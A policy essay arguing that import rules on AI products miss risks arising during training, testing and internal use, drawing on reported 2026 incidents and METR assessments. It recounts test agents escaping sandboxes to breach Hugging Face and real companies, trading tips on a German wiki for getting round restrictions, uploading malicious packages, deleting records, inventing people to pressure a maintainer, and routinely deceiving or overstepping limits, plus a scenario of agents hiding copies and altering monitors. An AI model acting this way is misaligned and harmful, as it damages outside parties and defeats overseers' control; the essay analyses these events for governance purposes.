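# AI risks that arise during development, and what import rules can do about them

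## Import rules and the stages of an AI model's life

An import-based rule protects a state's own market by setting conditions on the products that enter it. States apply such rules to toys, machinery, medicines and food, and the European Union's AI Act applies the same method to artificial intelligence. An AI model is a computer program whose behaviour comes from training, in which computers adjust billions of numbers, called weights, until the program does well on large amounts of data. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model. Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. A few companies build them, nearly all in the United States or China, so for most other countries a frontier model is a foreign product. The home state is where the developer is based and trains the model. An importing state is one whose market receives the model, or a service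 that runs on it, from another state.

Import rules suit goods that do nothing until somebody buys and uses them. Frontier models fit that description less well, because their developers run, test and use them before offering them to anyone else.

### The parts of an import-based rule

Four things describe an import rule: the event that triggers it, the person it binds, what the state can withhold, and when the state can act. Toys are a convenient example because the EU has just rewritten its toy law. *Regulation (EU) 2025/2509* (2025) replaces a directive from 2009. It entered into force on 1 January 2026 and applies from 1 August 2030, according to a guide by the law firm MAAK Law.

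The rule applies when a toy is "placed on the market", meaning made available on the Union market for the first time. Any supply in the course of a commercial activity counts, even if no money changes hands, so the rule covers a free toy in a cereal box but not a prototype on a workbench in Shenzhen. The Blue Guide, the European Commission's handbook on product law, treats a product made for one's own use as never placed on the market, unless the law on that type of product covers own use. The trade association EDANA reproduces the passage in *The Implementation of the General Product Safety Regulation*. The treatment of own use matters much more for AI than for toys, because the maker of a model is usually also its first user.

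The rules bind the businesses along the supply chain. The manufacturer is whoever makes the toy, or has it made, and markets it under their own name. The importer is a person established in the Union who places a foreign toy on the market there. An authority in Rotterdam would struggle to fine a factory on another continent, but it can easily act against the importer. Before placing the toy on the market, the importer must make sure that the manufacturer has assessed it against the safety requirements, drawn up the technical file and affixed the CE marking, which declares that the product complies. If the importer has reason to believe that the toy does not meet the requirements, they must keep it off the market.

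The state can withhold access to the market. Under the new regulation, customs officers may release a toy only after its registration number and commodity code match the entries in an EU database. A match proves only that the paperwork exists, and the regulation states that release is not proof of compliance. *Products Entering the Union Market*, a chapter of the EU's 2019 regulation on market surveillance, also lets border authorities suspend release if they have cause to believe that a product breaks Union law or presents a serious risk. They can then refuse release, a step that the European Commission's *Article 28(1) and 28(2) of Regulation (EU) 2019/1020* (2022) discusses. For toys already on sale, there are withdrawals, recalls and penalties.

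The state's own powers begin when a toy reaches the border or the shop, but the manufacturer's duties begin earlier. The manufacturer must design and make the toy to the required standard, analyse its chemical, mechanical, electrical and other hazards, and keep later batches as safe as the first. The rule therefore applies to work done in a foreign factory, but only if the manufacturer supplies the Union, no matter how dangerous the toys or the factory are.

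Enforcement is patchy even for toys. Inspectors in a customs operation between April and June 2025 found that more than half of 20,000 toys and small electronic appliances did not comply, as Agence Europe reported in *EU market is still facing an upsurge in non-compliant small packages*. The inspections concentrated on four large online sellers, so the figure doesn't estimate the rate in European toy shops. Enforcement gaps this large are tolerable when each faulty product harms one household and the rest can still be recalled.

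"Import rule" is a slightly loose name, because most product-safety rules bind domestic and foreign sellers alike. The European Union's toy regulation, for example, applies to new toys from European manufacturers as well as to toys from abroad. Such a rule works as an import rule wherever most of the suppliers are foreign. The EU imported €7.1 billion worth of toys in 2024, 80% of that from China, according to Eurostat figures in the Cyprus Mail's *UK remains top destination for European toy exports despite Brexit* (2025). These figures exclude toys that European firms make for their own market. A European rule on frontier models is in much the same position, because the main suppliers are American developers.

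### Harm from a product and harm from making it

The toy regulation targets one kind of harm, product harm, which a product causes in the place where someone uses it. A toy must not endanger its users or other people when it is used as intended or in a foreseeable way, "bearing in mind the behaviour of children". Barring an unsafe toy from a market works because the toy cannot cause harm there if it never arrives.

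Production harm is harm caused by making a product. A fire in a toy factory can kill workers, and the factory's waste may poison a nearby river, but the toys can still pass every test at a European port. An importing state may make decent production a condition of sale, but this works only if the manufacturer wants to sell there. As long as the damage stays near the factory, the factory's home state at least has both the authority and a motive to prevent it.

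Production can harm people in other countries even when no product crosses the border. In April 1986 a reactor at the Chernobyl power station in Soviet Ukraine exploded during a test, and the fallout spread across much of Europe. Import checks in Sweden or West Germany could not have stopped the fallout, because it came from running the reactor and arrived on the wind.

People disagree about where AI belongs in this scheme. Korzekwa (2023), in *Product safety is a poor model for AI governance*, describes a common type of policy proposal in which a developer builds a system, someone evaluates it, and the system is then either reworked or deployed. The underlying assumption is that failures do most of their damage after deployment. This is sensible for most technology. A bad brake line, for example, poses little danger to the public until the car is on a public road. Korzekwa gives two reasons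 not to apply this assumption to advanced AI. The first is that tests on a finished model are poor evidence of how it will behave later. In an experiment by the AI company OpenAI, human judges rewarded a simulated robot for grasping an object, and the robot learned to hold its hand between the object and the camera so that it appeared to be grasping it. The second is that a sufficiently capable system could escape its test environment and do serious damage before anyone has decided to deploy it.

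These objections weaken an import-based rule in different ways. Unreliable tests make the import check less effective, even for a model that the developer does want to sell abroad. Harm during development happens before any import check. Korzekwa wrote the essay in early 2023, arguing largely from toy experiments and general reasoning, and conceded that rules modeled on product safety might still be useful in combination with others. That seems right, because a model that helps its customers commit fraud causes harm as a product, and a condition on sale is a reasonable response.

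### From pretraining to sale abroad

How much falls outside the gate depends on what happens to a model before it gets there.

Development of a frontier model begins with pretraining, in which the developer runs thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months while the model learns to predict text, computer code and other data. The resulting model has broad knowledge but is awkward to use. Further training teaches it to follow instructions and carry out tasks, partly by showing it good examples (fine-tuning) and partly by rewarding successful attempts (reinforcement learning). Laws often identify frontier models by training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used in training. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on frontier models, sets the threshold at 10^26 operations. The count includes the original run and any later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning, according to the enacted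 text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in an online archive of AI laws. A model can therefore cross the threshold during training, before any customer uses it.

Testing overlaps with training. Staff check successive versions for faults and dangerous abilities, such as skill at breaking into computer systems. To test a model's abilities properly, they have to let it act, so they give it tools and tasks, normally inside a sandbox, a computing environment closed off from the rest of the world. Outside specialists sometimes take part. SB 53 does not count giving them access as deployment if the main purpose is to develop or evaluate the model. This makes sense, because treating every outside test as deployment would discourage such testing.

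The next stage is internal deployment, in which only the organisation that built a model uses it. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) separates this stage from development because the system is now producing value, though only for its maker. The paper cites an estimate by Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, that AI generated about 90% of the company's code. The version used inside a company may differ from the one that customers eventually see. Companies often keep "helpful-only" models, which are not trained to refuse harmful requests, for research, and an internal model may have permission to change the company's code or start new training runs. Internal models also change more often, because a company can retrain and modify them at any time, while a product with paying customers needs stable versions and release dates.

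To release a model is to make it available to outsiders, whether by selling it, giving access online, or publishing the weights for anyone to download. Sale abroad may follow months later or begin the same day, since an online service can open in fifty countries at once. A developer can also skip some countries, or never release a model at all.

In practice, these stages overlap. Developers keep training models that are already on sale, and they use one model internally to help build the next while still testing a third. Kwon and Casper argue that current AI laws inherit three assumptions from the regulation of product markets: that development and deployment happen at separate times, that risk comes from use by outsiders, and that legal duties begin at market entry. The toy regulation can rely on all three. For a frontier model, the whole development stage (training, testing and internal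 deployment) comes before market entry, and the model may have been doing real work for some time by then.

A model usually first crosses a border at release, and often there is nothing for customs to seize. When a customer in Lyon sends a request to a model running in a data centre in Iowa, the answer comes back but the weights stay in Iowa. EU law already handles a milder version of this problem for goods sold online. Baker McKenzie's *Update of the content of the European Commission's Blue Guide* explains that, under the Blue Guide, these goods must meet EU rules if the seller is offering them to end-users in the EU. Signs of such an offer include delivery to EU addresses, acceptance of payment from EU buyers and the use of EU languages. A rule on AI services can also apply to the offer, which lets the state forbid it even when no physical product crosses the border. Published weights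 are harder to control, because anyone in any country can copy the file within minutes and the developer cannot recall it.

Models can also cross borders less visibly, before anyone sells them. A developer may rent a foreign data centre for training, or give its engineers in another country access to the model. A thief may copy the weights. A rule that applies only from the first supply to the market would normally not cover these cases.

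### What counts as catastrophic

The harms that matter here are those large enough for other states to have a stake in them, unlike a failed training run or a deleted database. SB 53 has a usable definition of such harms. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a paper for the think tank Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, reports that the law has already inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois.

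In the text that AGORA reproduces, a catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage to or loss of property. The harm must arise from a single incident, and in that incident the model must do at least one of these things:

- give expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
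- carry out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or do something else without it that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it;
- evade the control of its developer or user.

The harm must come from a single incident, so a cyberattack that destroys $1.2 billion of property qualifies, but a thousand separate frauds at $2 million each do not, even though they cost $2 billion in total. The definition also excludes information that people could get in much the same form from a source other than an AI model, lawful activity of the federal government, and harm from a model combined with other software where the model contributed nothing material. The thresholds are a legislature's choice, and an accident that killed 45 people would be serious despite falling below them, but they give a fixed standard for comparing scenarios.

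Under California's definition, the risk may arise from a developer's "development, storage, use, or deployment" of a model. The state's legislators therefore thought a model could kill dozens of people, or destroy a billion dollars' worth of property, while still in training or stored on its developer's servers. The toy regulation has no counterpart, because nobody expects a toy to harm children abroad before it leaves the factory.

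An import-based rule can deal with a catastrophe that begins with a sale. But in July 2026, two models that OpenAI was still testing internally escaped their sandbox and hacked Hugging Face, an online platform for sharing AI models (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). Which catastrophic harms can happen before an import-based rule is triggered, or without it ever being triggered?

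## Harm abroad from models still in training or testing

A model can damage computers in another country before anyone has bought it, because its developer lets it act during training and testing. If the model can reach the internet from its test environment, it can also reach other people's systems. Between January and July 2026, models from OpenAI and Anthropic got into outside systems this way several times, and at least one of those systems was abroad.

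### From a test to a stranger's server

On its own, a language model only produces text. A developer turns it into an agent by connecting it to software that runs the commands it writes. The model writes a command, reads the result and writes the next one, often for a long time. In a set of cyber tests that Anthropic examined, single runs took roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work.

The agent also needs a goal. In a capture-the-flag exercise, a common test of hacking skill, testers hide secret information on another machine and ask the agent to break in and fetch it. They often switch off the classifiers, separate filters that block dangerous activity when customers use the model. OpenAI (2026) says it does this to estimate the most that a model can do, which a test with the filters on could understate.

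The model must also be able to reach systems outside its sandbox. Few sandboxes are completely sealed, because many tasks need software packages or web pages from outside. In the 2026 cases, some testers left internet access on deliberately, others left it on by mistake, and some agents exploited a flaw in the surrounding software.

An agent is most likely to use such an opening when it cannot finish its task inside its environment. On 8 May 2026, an OpenAI training run included a spreadsheet task that was unintentionally impossible, because it depended on online files and the agent had no internet access. According to OpenAI's August technical report, the agent kept looking for a solution and tried but failed to get online. By 26 May, other agents had got online.

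A model in training or testing can cause harm abroad without having any customers and without any intent to do harm. An agent looking for an answer file will search wherever the file seems likely to be, and a server in Frankfurt is about as easy to reach from California as one in Oregon.

### Why a check before release comes too late

Korzekwa anticipated much of this in a 2023 essay. Korzekwa argued that product-safety rules protect people by allowing only verified systems to have influence, so they fail if a system can gain influence without permission, for example by copying itself, breaking into other computers or manipulating the staff who work on it. Korzekwa added that an escape may take little skill. The Morris worm, a self-copying program released in 1988, could not plan, yet within 24 hours it had hit about 6,000 of the roughly 60,000 computers then on the internet. Korzekwa also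 pointed out that most arguments for catastrophic risk from AI apply equally whether the system gains its influence before or after release.

In January 2025 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, criticised AI companies' own safety policies, many of which centred on tests before public release. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* argues that a powerful model, unlike most products, can endanger people who never become customers. Thieves may steal it, the developer's staff may misuse it, and AI agents may pursue goals that nobody intended, possibly even during training. People who handle dangerous pathogens or nuclear technology must already take strong security measures long before anyone deploys the results, and METR wanted the same requirement for developers of powerful AI.

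According to a footnote to the post, a company can end customer misuse of a model by withdrawing it from sale. But the company still has the weights, which someone may steal even if it never trains the model further.

METR thought checks before release were probably necessary, because they can catch a model that would help customers commit cybercrime. But it also wanted developers to test for dangerous abilities before widespread internal use, forecast what the next model will be able to do, secure a model's weights before building a stronger one, and tell the public what they find.

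Moving the check earlier would not be enough by itself, because testing for a dangerous ability usually means letting the model use it. Three of the four main cases from 2026 happened during tests of how well the models could hack. Earlier tests therefore help only if the containment is strong enough for a model whose abilities nobody has measured yet.

### OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face

Two OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face during ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit security flaws. One was GPT-5.6 Sol, a commercial model running without its usual safeguards. The other, which did most of the damage, was a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release.

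On 8 July agents in the test began reaching the public internet. They inferred that Hugging Face might hold the solutions to their tasks, and over the following days they broke in to look for them. By 13 July they had run their own commands on 41 of the units that process datasets for Hugging Face's users. According to OpenAI, they had also obtained passwords and keys to Hugging Face's live systems, seen a limited amount of internal data and downloaded four private code repositories. Four accounts on other online services were also affected.

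Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reported that Hugging Face later reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events. The agents had coordinated through an improvised message board inside OpenAI's systems. In a letter to OpenAI that drew on the published investigations, Casar (2026), a member of the US Congress, put the number of agents on the board at roughly 1,200. About 700 of them took part in the attack.

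OpenAI was slow to find out about the intrusion. Hugging Face's staff detected and stopped it, and announced it on 16 July. OpenAI's own monitoring raised an alert on 19 July, and the company connected the alert to the intrusion the next day. It went public on 21 July. By then Hugging Face had already gone to the FBI, according to a letter from the Iowa Attorney General (2026) and 14 other state attorneys general, which relied on press reports. Casar complained that OpenAI's reply to Congress, dated 31 August, did not name any agency that the company itself had notified.

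A security tool flagged odd activity in the research environment on 27 June, but the staff on call advised that the test did not need to stop. On 5 July, after an outage, OpenAI discovered that agents had taken over an internal software service. It took the service offline, blocked the weaknesses it knew about and resumed cyber tests on 7 July. The agents escaped again a day later. OpenAI concedes that, with hindsight, some early signals could have triggered an earlier response.

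One American company's software broke into another, Hugging Face, which is based in New York but also has a Paris office and users almost everywhere. The agents targeted Hugging Face because it seemed likely to have the answers, and they would presumably have targeted a university server in Zurich for the same reason.

### The German wiki

The clearest example of a cross-border effect, though the least dramatic, involves DseWiki, a German-language site for programmers that anyone can edit. According to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026), the site had received about 20 edits in a decade. OpenAI's agents found it in May 2026.

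The agents had to look up information on the web. According to the researchers' report, quoted by Clark (2026) in *Import AI 472*, they were supposed to be able to read web pages but not write on them. But they used the wiki as a noticeboard, where they asked each other for answers, pooled results and traded tips on getting around their restrictions. Half a year earlier, the site's owner would have had no reason to think about OpenAI's training methods.

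Willison (2026), in *OpenAI’s rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis*, reports that agents started posting on DseWiki on 24 May, after making test edits on another wiki page on 11 May. A human moderator began cleaning up on 2 June. Activity rose sharply on 16 June, with about 13,000 edits over the next week, and when the moderator deleted pages, the agents made backup copies. The posts stopped on 22 June, apart from a last burst on 1 and 2 July.

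Published counts range from 15,000 to 18,000, partly because they cover different things. noze's *Agents coordinating without being told to* counts about 18,000 messages across a handful of public wikis between 11 May and 22 June. ICT Business' *OpenAI Agents Utilize Dormant German Wiki as Coordination Hub* counts nearly 17,000 agent edits on DseWiki alone, close to SiliconANGLE's figure. Reuters' "more than 15,000" is consistent with both. Ars Technica's *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki* (2026) places all 18,000 on DseWiki, which probably merges the two totals. The best reading is therefore about 17,000 on DseWiki and 18,000 overall.

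The durations differ for a similar reason. The six weeks run from 11 May to 22 June, and "about two months" includes the July burst. SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Agents Hijack Another Victim Website* gives three months, which is longer than the period covered by the dated edits, unless it counts each of May, June and July as a full month.

The moderator had treated the posts as something to delete, and it took outsiders to identify their source publicly. Seetharaman and Satter report in *Exclusive-OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring* that Sydney Von Arx, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Nightingale, and researcher Cormac Slade Byrd found the site in late August while searching the internet for unauthorised activity by AI agents. About half of the agents' user names suggested a link to OpenAI, and the company confirmed the incident after the story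 appeared on 4 September.

When OpenAI knew is murkier. The researchers saw visits to the wiki from addresses linked to the company shortly before the posts stopped in June, and inferred that its staff had noticed. Reuters' unnamed sources said only that OpenAI officials had learned of the incident "weeks ago". OpenAI's public statement gave no date, according to Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*. On 7 September the European Commission confirmed that it had an incident report from OpenAI but would not say when it had arrived. (The AI Act has reporting duties for some models, and whether they cover a model at this stage is a separate legal question.)

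The known damage is a flooded website and a moderator's wasted time. One outside expert, Lukasz Olejnik of King's College London, considered the agents' efforts to tamper with the site a hacking attempt, which OpenAI disputed. Other investigators soon found that the agents had used more than ten other websites. Reuters' *Open AI's rogue agents used more sites than known* (2026) judged that this activity was not hacking and was in some ways closer to spam. That sounds right, though it is unusual for spam to be restored as fast as a volunteer can delete it.

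### Connected by mistake, connected on purpose

OpenAI's disclosure in July led Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the review found three incidents in which its Claude models had entered the systems of real organisations. All three happened in capture-the-flag exercises from an outside partner, Irregular. Claude had internet access because of a misunderstanding between the two companies, although its instructions said it had none.

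In the most serious incident, the exercise's fictional target happened to share a name with a real company's website. Claude Opus 4.7 broke into the real company in four separate runs, took credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. Anthropic later reported that the model also deleted records. In another exercise, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public library from which programmers install Python software. The package stayed up for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One belonged to a security company, and the model used credentials from it to get further into that company's infrastructure. An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, but stopped once it had identified the target as real in its reasoning.

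None of the victims had reported the incidents when Anthropic found them on 23 and 24 July. Anthropic sent notices to the three organisations on 27 July. By the end of the month it had reached two of them, and neither had detected anything. Its account mentions no public authority. In August Anthropic found a fourth incident, from January, which the first search had missed.

At first Anthropic thought these were mainly operational failures, in which the models treated real systems as part of a simulation because the instructions said it was one. It later changed its mind. Its researchers reran Mythos 5 from points within the PyPI incident and altered the evidence it saw. Clearer signs that the systems were real made the model more likely to acknowledge possible harm, but it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. The research model's decision to stop also looks less reassuring, because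 it kept attacking in most reruns. Anthropic now attributes the incidents partly to biased reasoning and recklessness in the models themselves, and admits that its checks before release had not detected a problem this severe.

OpenAI (2026) reported on 4 August that one of its models, also running in Irregular's faulty environment, had broken into a real website after a similar coincidence of names.

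The *Incident Report* from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) covers 122 runs of a cyber exercise with seven models. AISI, a government body that tests frontier models, deliberately left internet access on so that agents could download tools, as a human attacker would. In 10 of the runs, between 25 and 28 July, agents took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took two.

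In the worst incident, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public software project. It invented several people and used them to press the project's maintainer to approve the code, but the maintainer refused. AISI's security staff noticed unusual outgoing traffic on 28 July and shut down the tests within about an hour. They have found no resulting harm, though AISI says that several cases came close to causing harm and that avoiding it depended on human vigilance.

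AISI was testing these foreign models as a trusted tester, without the filters that ordinary customers cannot remove. The risk had therefore reached an importing state by a route other than a normal sale.

| | Hugging Face | German wiki | Claude tests | UK AISI test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stage | Internal cyber test | Web research during training or testing | Cyber tests of the kind Anthropic runs before release | Cyber test by a government institute |
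| Released? | Main model never meant for release; GPT-5.6 Sol commercially available | Model not publicly identified | Opus 4.7 and Mythos 5 are production models; the third is internal | GPT-5.6 Sol commercially available; Mythos 5 by invitation |
| Developer and victim | US; US headquarters | US; Germany | US; countries not disclosed | US models tested in the UK; targets' countries not disclosed |
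| Scale | About 1,200 agents, 700 in the attack | About 17,000 edits | Six runs in three incidents; a fourth incident found later | 19 actions in 10 of 122 runs |
| Damage | Stolen credentials, some data, four code repositories | Flooded site, clean-up work | Stolen credentials, data access, deleted records | No resulting harm found |
| Who noticed | Hugging Face, then OpenAI | Moderator; later outside researchers | Anthropic, after OpenAI's disclosure | AISI |
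| Authorities told | FBI, by Hugging Face, before OpenAI made the link | European Commission, date undisclosed | None mentioned | AISI is itself a government body and knew on 28 July |

### How far the cases support the argument

Several incidents from two of the leading developers show that models in training and testing can affect outsiders who have no dealings with the developer. In the wiki case, those outsiders were in another country. These incidents contradict the assumption that a model is harmless until its release.

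The evidence on severity is much weaker, and none of these incidents came close to California's threshold for a catastrophic risk. The Hugging Face breach resembles one kind of conduct in the state's definition, a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, but stealing an answer key is far less harmful than shutting down a hospital. Harm on that scale would require different targets, and probably models that persist for reasons beyond finishing a test. Korzekwa expected advanced systems to seek influence because it is useful. The agents of 2026 did collect passwords and administrator rights, but both companies describe this as a by-product of narrow attempts to complete the assigned task.

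Testers had removed the models' safeguards, and in the cyber tests they had told the models to attack something. Anthropic found that the classifiers on its public model, Claude Fable 5, would have blocked the three incidents it studied in depth. The cases are therefore little evidence of the risk to an ordinary customer, but they remain good evidence about development, because removing safeguards is a normal part of testing frontier models. Such incidents can also happen without a hacking exercise, since the agents in the German wiki case were answering research questions.

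It is hard to say how often this happens. Agents overstepped in 8% of AISI's runs, and Anthropic's first review found six bad runs in 141,006, or about one in 23,500, but neither figure is a rate for the industry. They differ mostly because AISI gave every agent open internet access and a hard task, which it had misconfigured in some runs, while Anthropic searched a large collection of runs in which Claude might have been able to get online.

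The list of known incidents is almost certainly incomplete. Anthropic looked for incidents because OpenAI had disclosed a breach, and it found the January one only while gathering transcripts for METR. The wiki became known because a few researchers went looking. Nolan reports that US law did not require OpenAI to disclose such incidents. Later in September, according to CPO Magazine, the Australian government revealed that an OpenAI agent had breached a national health portal in June. This would be a more serious cross-border case than the wiki if the agent was in training or testing, but ordinary product harm if it was working for a customer.

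Most of the detail also comes from the companies whose models misbehaved. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt spent a total of six days at OpenAI for *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), the main outside check on the company's account. Casar objected that they could examine only the period from 26 June to 13 July, which left out the message boards in May and the later compromise of OpenAI's own systems. I doubt a company would invent a breach of this kind, but it might well miss or understate one.

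Better containment would have prevented much of this harm. Anthropic believes its incidents would not have happened if the test environments had been cut off from the internet as intended. The models may also be improving. In a simulated version of the PyPI exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with roughly 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. But 30% is still high when a correctly configured network is the only safeguard, and the developers' networks have not been dependable.

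For import rules, whether the models have been released matters more than these percentages. A state that buys GPT-5.6 Sol or Opus 4.7 has some leverage over the developer, and can at least ask how it tests the models it sells. The prototype that led the attack on Hugging Face was never going to be sold. A few OpenAI staff used it for research, and until July hardly anyone outside the company had reason to know it existed.

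## Risk from models used only inside the developer or its home state

The prototype that led the attack on Hugging Face behaved unusually, but companies often have models that nobody outside can use. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) collects the few public examples of how long models stay internal. OpenAI had GPT-4 for six months before releasing it. It finished Voice Engine, a speech generator, in late 2022 and made it public in early 2024. An Anthropic employee told a journalist that the company had a model as capable as ChatGPT in May 2022, half a year before ChatGPT came out. Three cases from several years ago are not enough to estimate an average gap, but they show that it can last six months or more.

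Stix and colleagues expect companies to keep more models for internal use. A company may gain more from using a model to automate its researchers' work than from selling access to it, and selling access also lets competitors use the model. The start-up Safe Superintelligence has announced only one product, an AI far more capable than people, so it will probably never sell the models it builds along the way.

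A model used only inside its developer or home state can still do harm abroad. Its agents may escape the company's control, or it may speed up AI research so much that safety work cannot keep pace. A thief may copy it, or the people in charge of it may use it to gain power.

### Agents running without permission

An agent that helps build the next model needs a lot of access, which Stix and colleagues divide into permission to read, write and execute. The agent has to read the company's code and research, write new code, and run experiments on large numbers of chips. It may also be able to add its changes to the company's systems directly. Engineers normally review such changes, but agents may soon produce code faster than people can read it. The company also has less commercial reason to perfect the safeguards on a tool for its own staff, because no customer will complain.

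A rogue deployment is a group of AI agents running on their own without the knowledge or permission of the people responsible for them. Stix and colleagues imagine how one might begin. A company tells a model to improve AI research, and the model cuts the cost of training to a third. The impressed developers give it more computing power and more freedom. It then runs into slow ethics reviews and staff who want to change its goal. Quietly working around a rule helps it finish the task, so further training rewards the habit. Eventually it hides copies of itself, takes administrator rights in the company's data centres and alters the systems that monitor it.

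The reasoning behind this story is called instrumental convergence. Almost any ambitious goal is easier to reach with more resources and without interruption, so a model may come to act to gain resources and avoid interruption, whatever its developers asked for. A long task with obstacles can be enough to produce this behavior, even without malice.

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot assessment of how far real agents had come along this path. The assessment covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI from 16 February to 16 March 2026. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw chains of thought, the working notes a model writes before it answers. The companies also shared unpublished information about the models' capabilities, how staff used and monitored them, and the pace of progress.

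METR then asked whether internal agents had the means, motive and opportunity to start a rogue deployment. It concluded that they plausibly had all three for a small one, but lacked the means to make it highly robust. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), this means the agents could not have hidden a rogue deployment of significant size from an active company investigation, or kept one running against a high-priority effort to shut it down.

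The agents could finish software projects that would take a human expert days or weeks when success was easy to check. They did much worse at strategic judgement, stealth and predicting what an opponent would do. On hard tasks they routinely deceived people or overstepped their limits to finish, or to look as if they had. But outside artificial scenarios, METR knew of no agent that had taken egregious action to gain long-term power.

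A realistic rogue deployment in early 2026 would therefore have been modest, perhaps a few agents using the company's chips without permission until somebody noticed. METR expected this to change within months and planned to repeat the exercise late in the year. The large and slowly detected attack on Hugging Face in July fits that forecast fairly well, although staff had started the test in which the agents were running.

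METR acknowledges weaknesses in its pilot. Any company could withdraw without public notice before it approved the release of its information. Companies could also remove non-public details, and METR mentioned a removal only if it considered the details highly relevant to the risk. To protect its working relationships, METR left out some unflattering claims that it thought were neither well supported nor central. These practices would tend to make the published account milder, so the warning about small rogue deployments is easier to trust than the reassurance about large ones.

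A rogue deployment may cross no border at first, because the agents run on the developer's own machines. It reaches other countries when the agents attack a foreign system or copy their weights to a server abroad. An import check would catch neither, because nobody has offered a product for import. METR's method suits the problem better, because METR assesses a whole company at intervals, without waiting for it to release a model.

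The one indirect link to the market is that a rogue agent could tamper with the training of a successor that the company later sells. An importing state could test that successor, but it would probably miss any flaw that the developer had missed despite all its access.

### How automated research could feed on itself

Automated AI research means using AI models to build their successors. Models already write training software and prepare data, and with more skill they could also choose research problems, design experiments and run them. They would then produce a better model, which would take over the research and produce a better one still. Stix and colleagues describe this as a self-reinforcing loop and fear that people will check less and less of the work as it speeds up.

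They illustrate the scale with algorithmic efficiency, meaning how little computing power is needed to reach a given performance. They assume that efficiency normally triples each year, so a developer can match today's model next year with a third of the computing power. If AI researchers raise the yearly gain to ninefold, the company makes a normal year's progress in six months, because the square root of 9 is 3. Stix and colleagues call this a tripling because the yearly factor goes from 3 to 9, but the same progress takes half the time, so it is twice as fast.

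That is a single jump in speed. Whether the speed keeps rising depends on which of two effects is stronger. Better software lets the same chips do more research, but each further improvement is harder to find. *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, from the research organisation Forethought, compares these effects on the assumption that AI does all the research and the stock of chips stays fixed. It defines r as the number of times software capacity doubles when the total research ever done doubles once. Progress accelerates if r is above 1 but slows down if r is below 1, even with no humans in the loop.

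Forethought's toy example starts with one AI researcher that writes one paper a month. Two papers double the software's efficiency, so the first doubling takes two months. The same chips can then run two AI researchers, and after the next doubling they can run four.

| | Papers needed for each doubling | AI researchers at work | Months for each doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progress slows | 2, then 6, then 18 | 1, then 2, then 4 | 2, then 3, then 4.5 |
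| Progress accelerates | 2, then 3, then 4.5 | 1, then 2, then 4 | 2, then 1.5, then about 1.1 |

Ideas get harder to find in both rows. In the upper row, the work needed for each doubling triples while the workforce only doubles, so each doubling takes 1.5 times as long as the last. In the lower row, the work grows by only half, so each doubling takes three quarters as long as the last. These shrinking periods add up to eight months (2 divided by 1 − 0.75), when progress in the toy model becomes infinite, though real progress would hit physical limits first.

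For software to double, total research must grow by a factor of 2^(1/r). Each doubling of software also doubles the research workforce, so the next doubling takes 2^(1/r) ÷ 2 times as long. With r at 3, that ratio is 0.63. If the first doubling took a month, the next ones would take 19 days, 12 days and just under 8 days. With r at 0.7, the ratio is 1.35, so each doubling takes longer than the last, but software capacity would still grow about thirtyfold in the first year, which would leave regulators little time. Forethought thinks the best systems improve at roughly that rate today, when they also benefit from more and better chips.

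Past data give only a rough idea of r. Forethought relies most on an estimate for image recognition by the research group Epoch AI, which has a middle value of 1.4 and a range of 0.8 to 2.4. Epoch's central estimates for other software include 0.8 for computer chess and 1.1 for linear programming, a method of optimisation. Forethought adjusts upward for gains these figures leave out, such as better fine-tuning and entirely new abilities, and its best guess is about 1 to 4. The adjustments are loose, and without them the evidence would be compatible with either row of the table.

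The strongest doubt is about the supply of chips. Researchers made past discoveries while computing power was growing fast, and they used much of it for experiments. If the number of chips stopped growing, a million AI researchers might spend their time waiting to use them. Forethought replies that better software reduces the computing power each experiment needs, and that small experiments can stand in for large ones. For example, OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of its computing power. This reply is reasonable for methods that work at every size, but weaker for any whose value only shows in very large models.

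### Has AI research already sped up?

The best evidence comes from Anthropic, where METR spent 11 weeks between August and October 2026 (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). METR reviewed test results for released and unreleased models, data on computing power and staffing, and employee surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees. It estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks at about twice their earlier pace. Faster growth in training compute did not explain the change, and METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance.

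The uncertainty is large. Lorica gives a range of 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace, depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and 1.4 times when the comparison includes other companies' models. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives a range of about 1.3 to 3. Readers cannot examine much of the basis for these figures. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, because it might help competitors.

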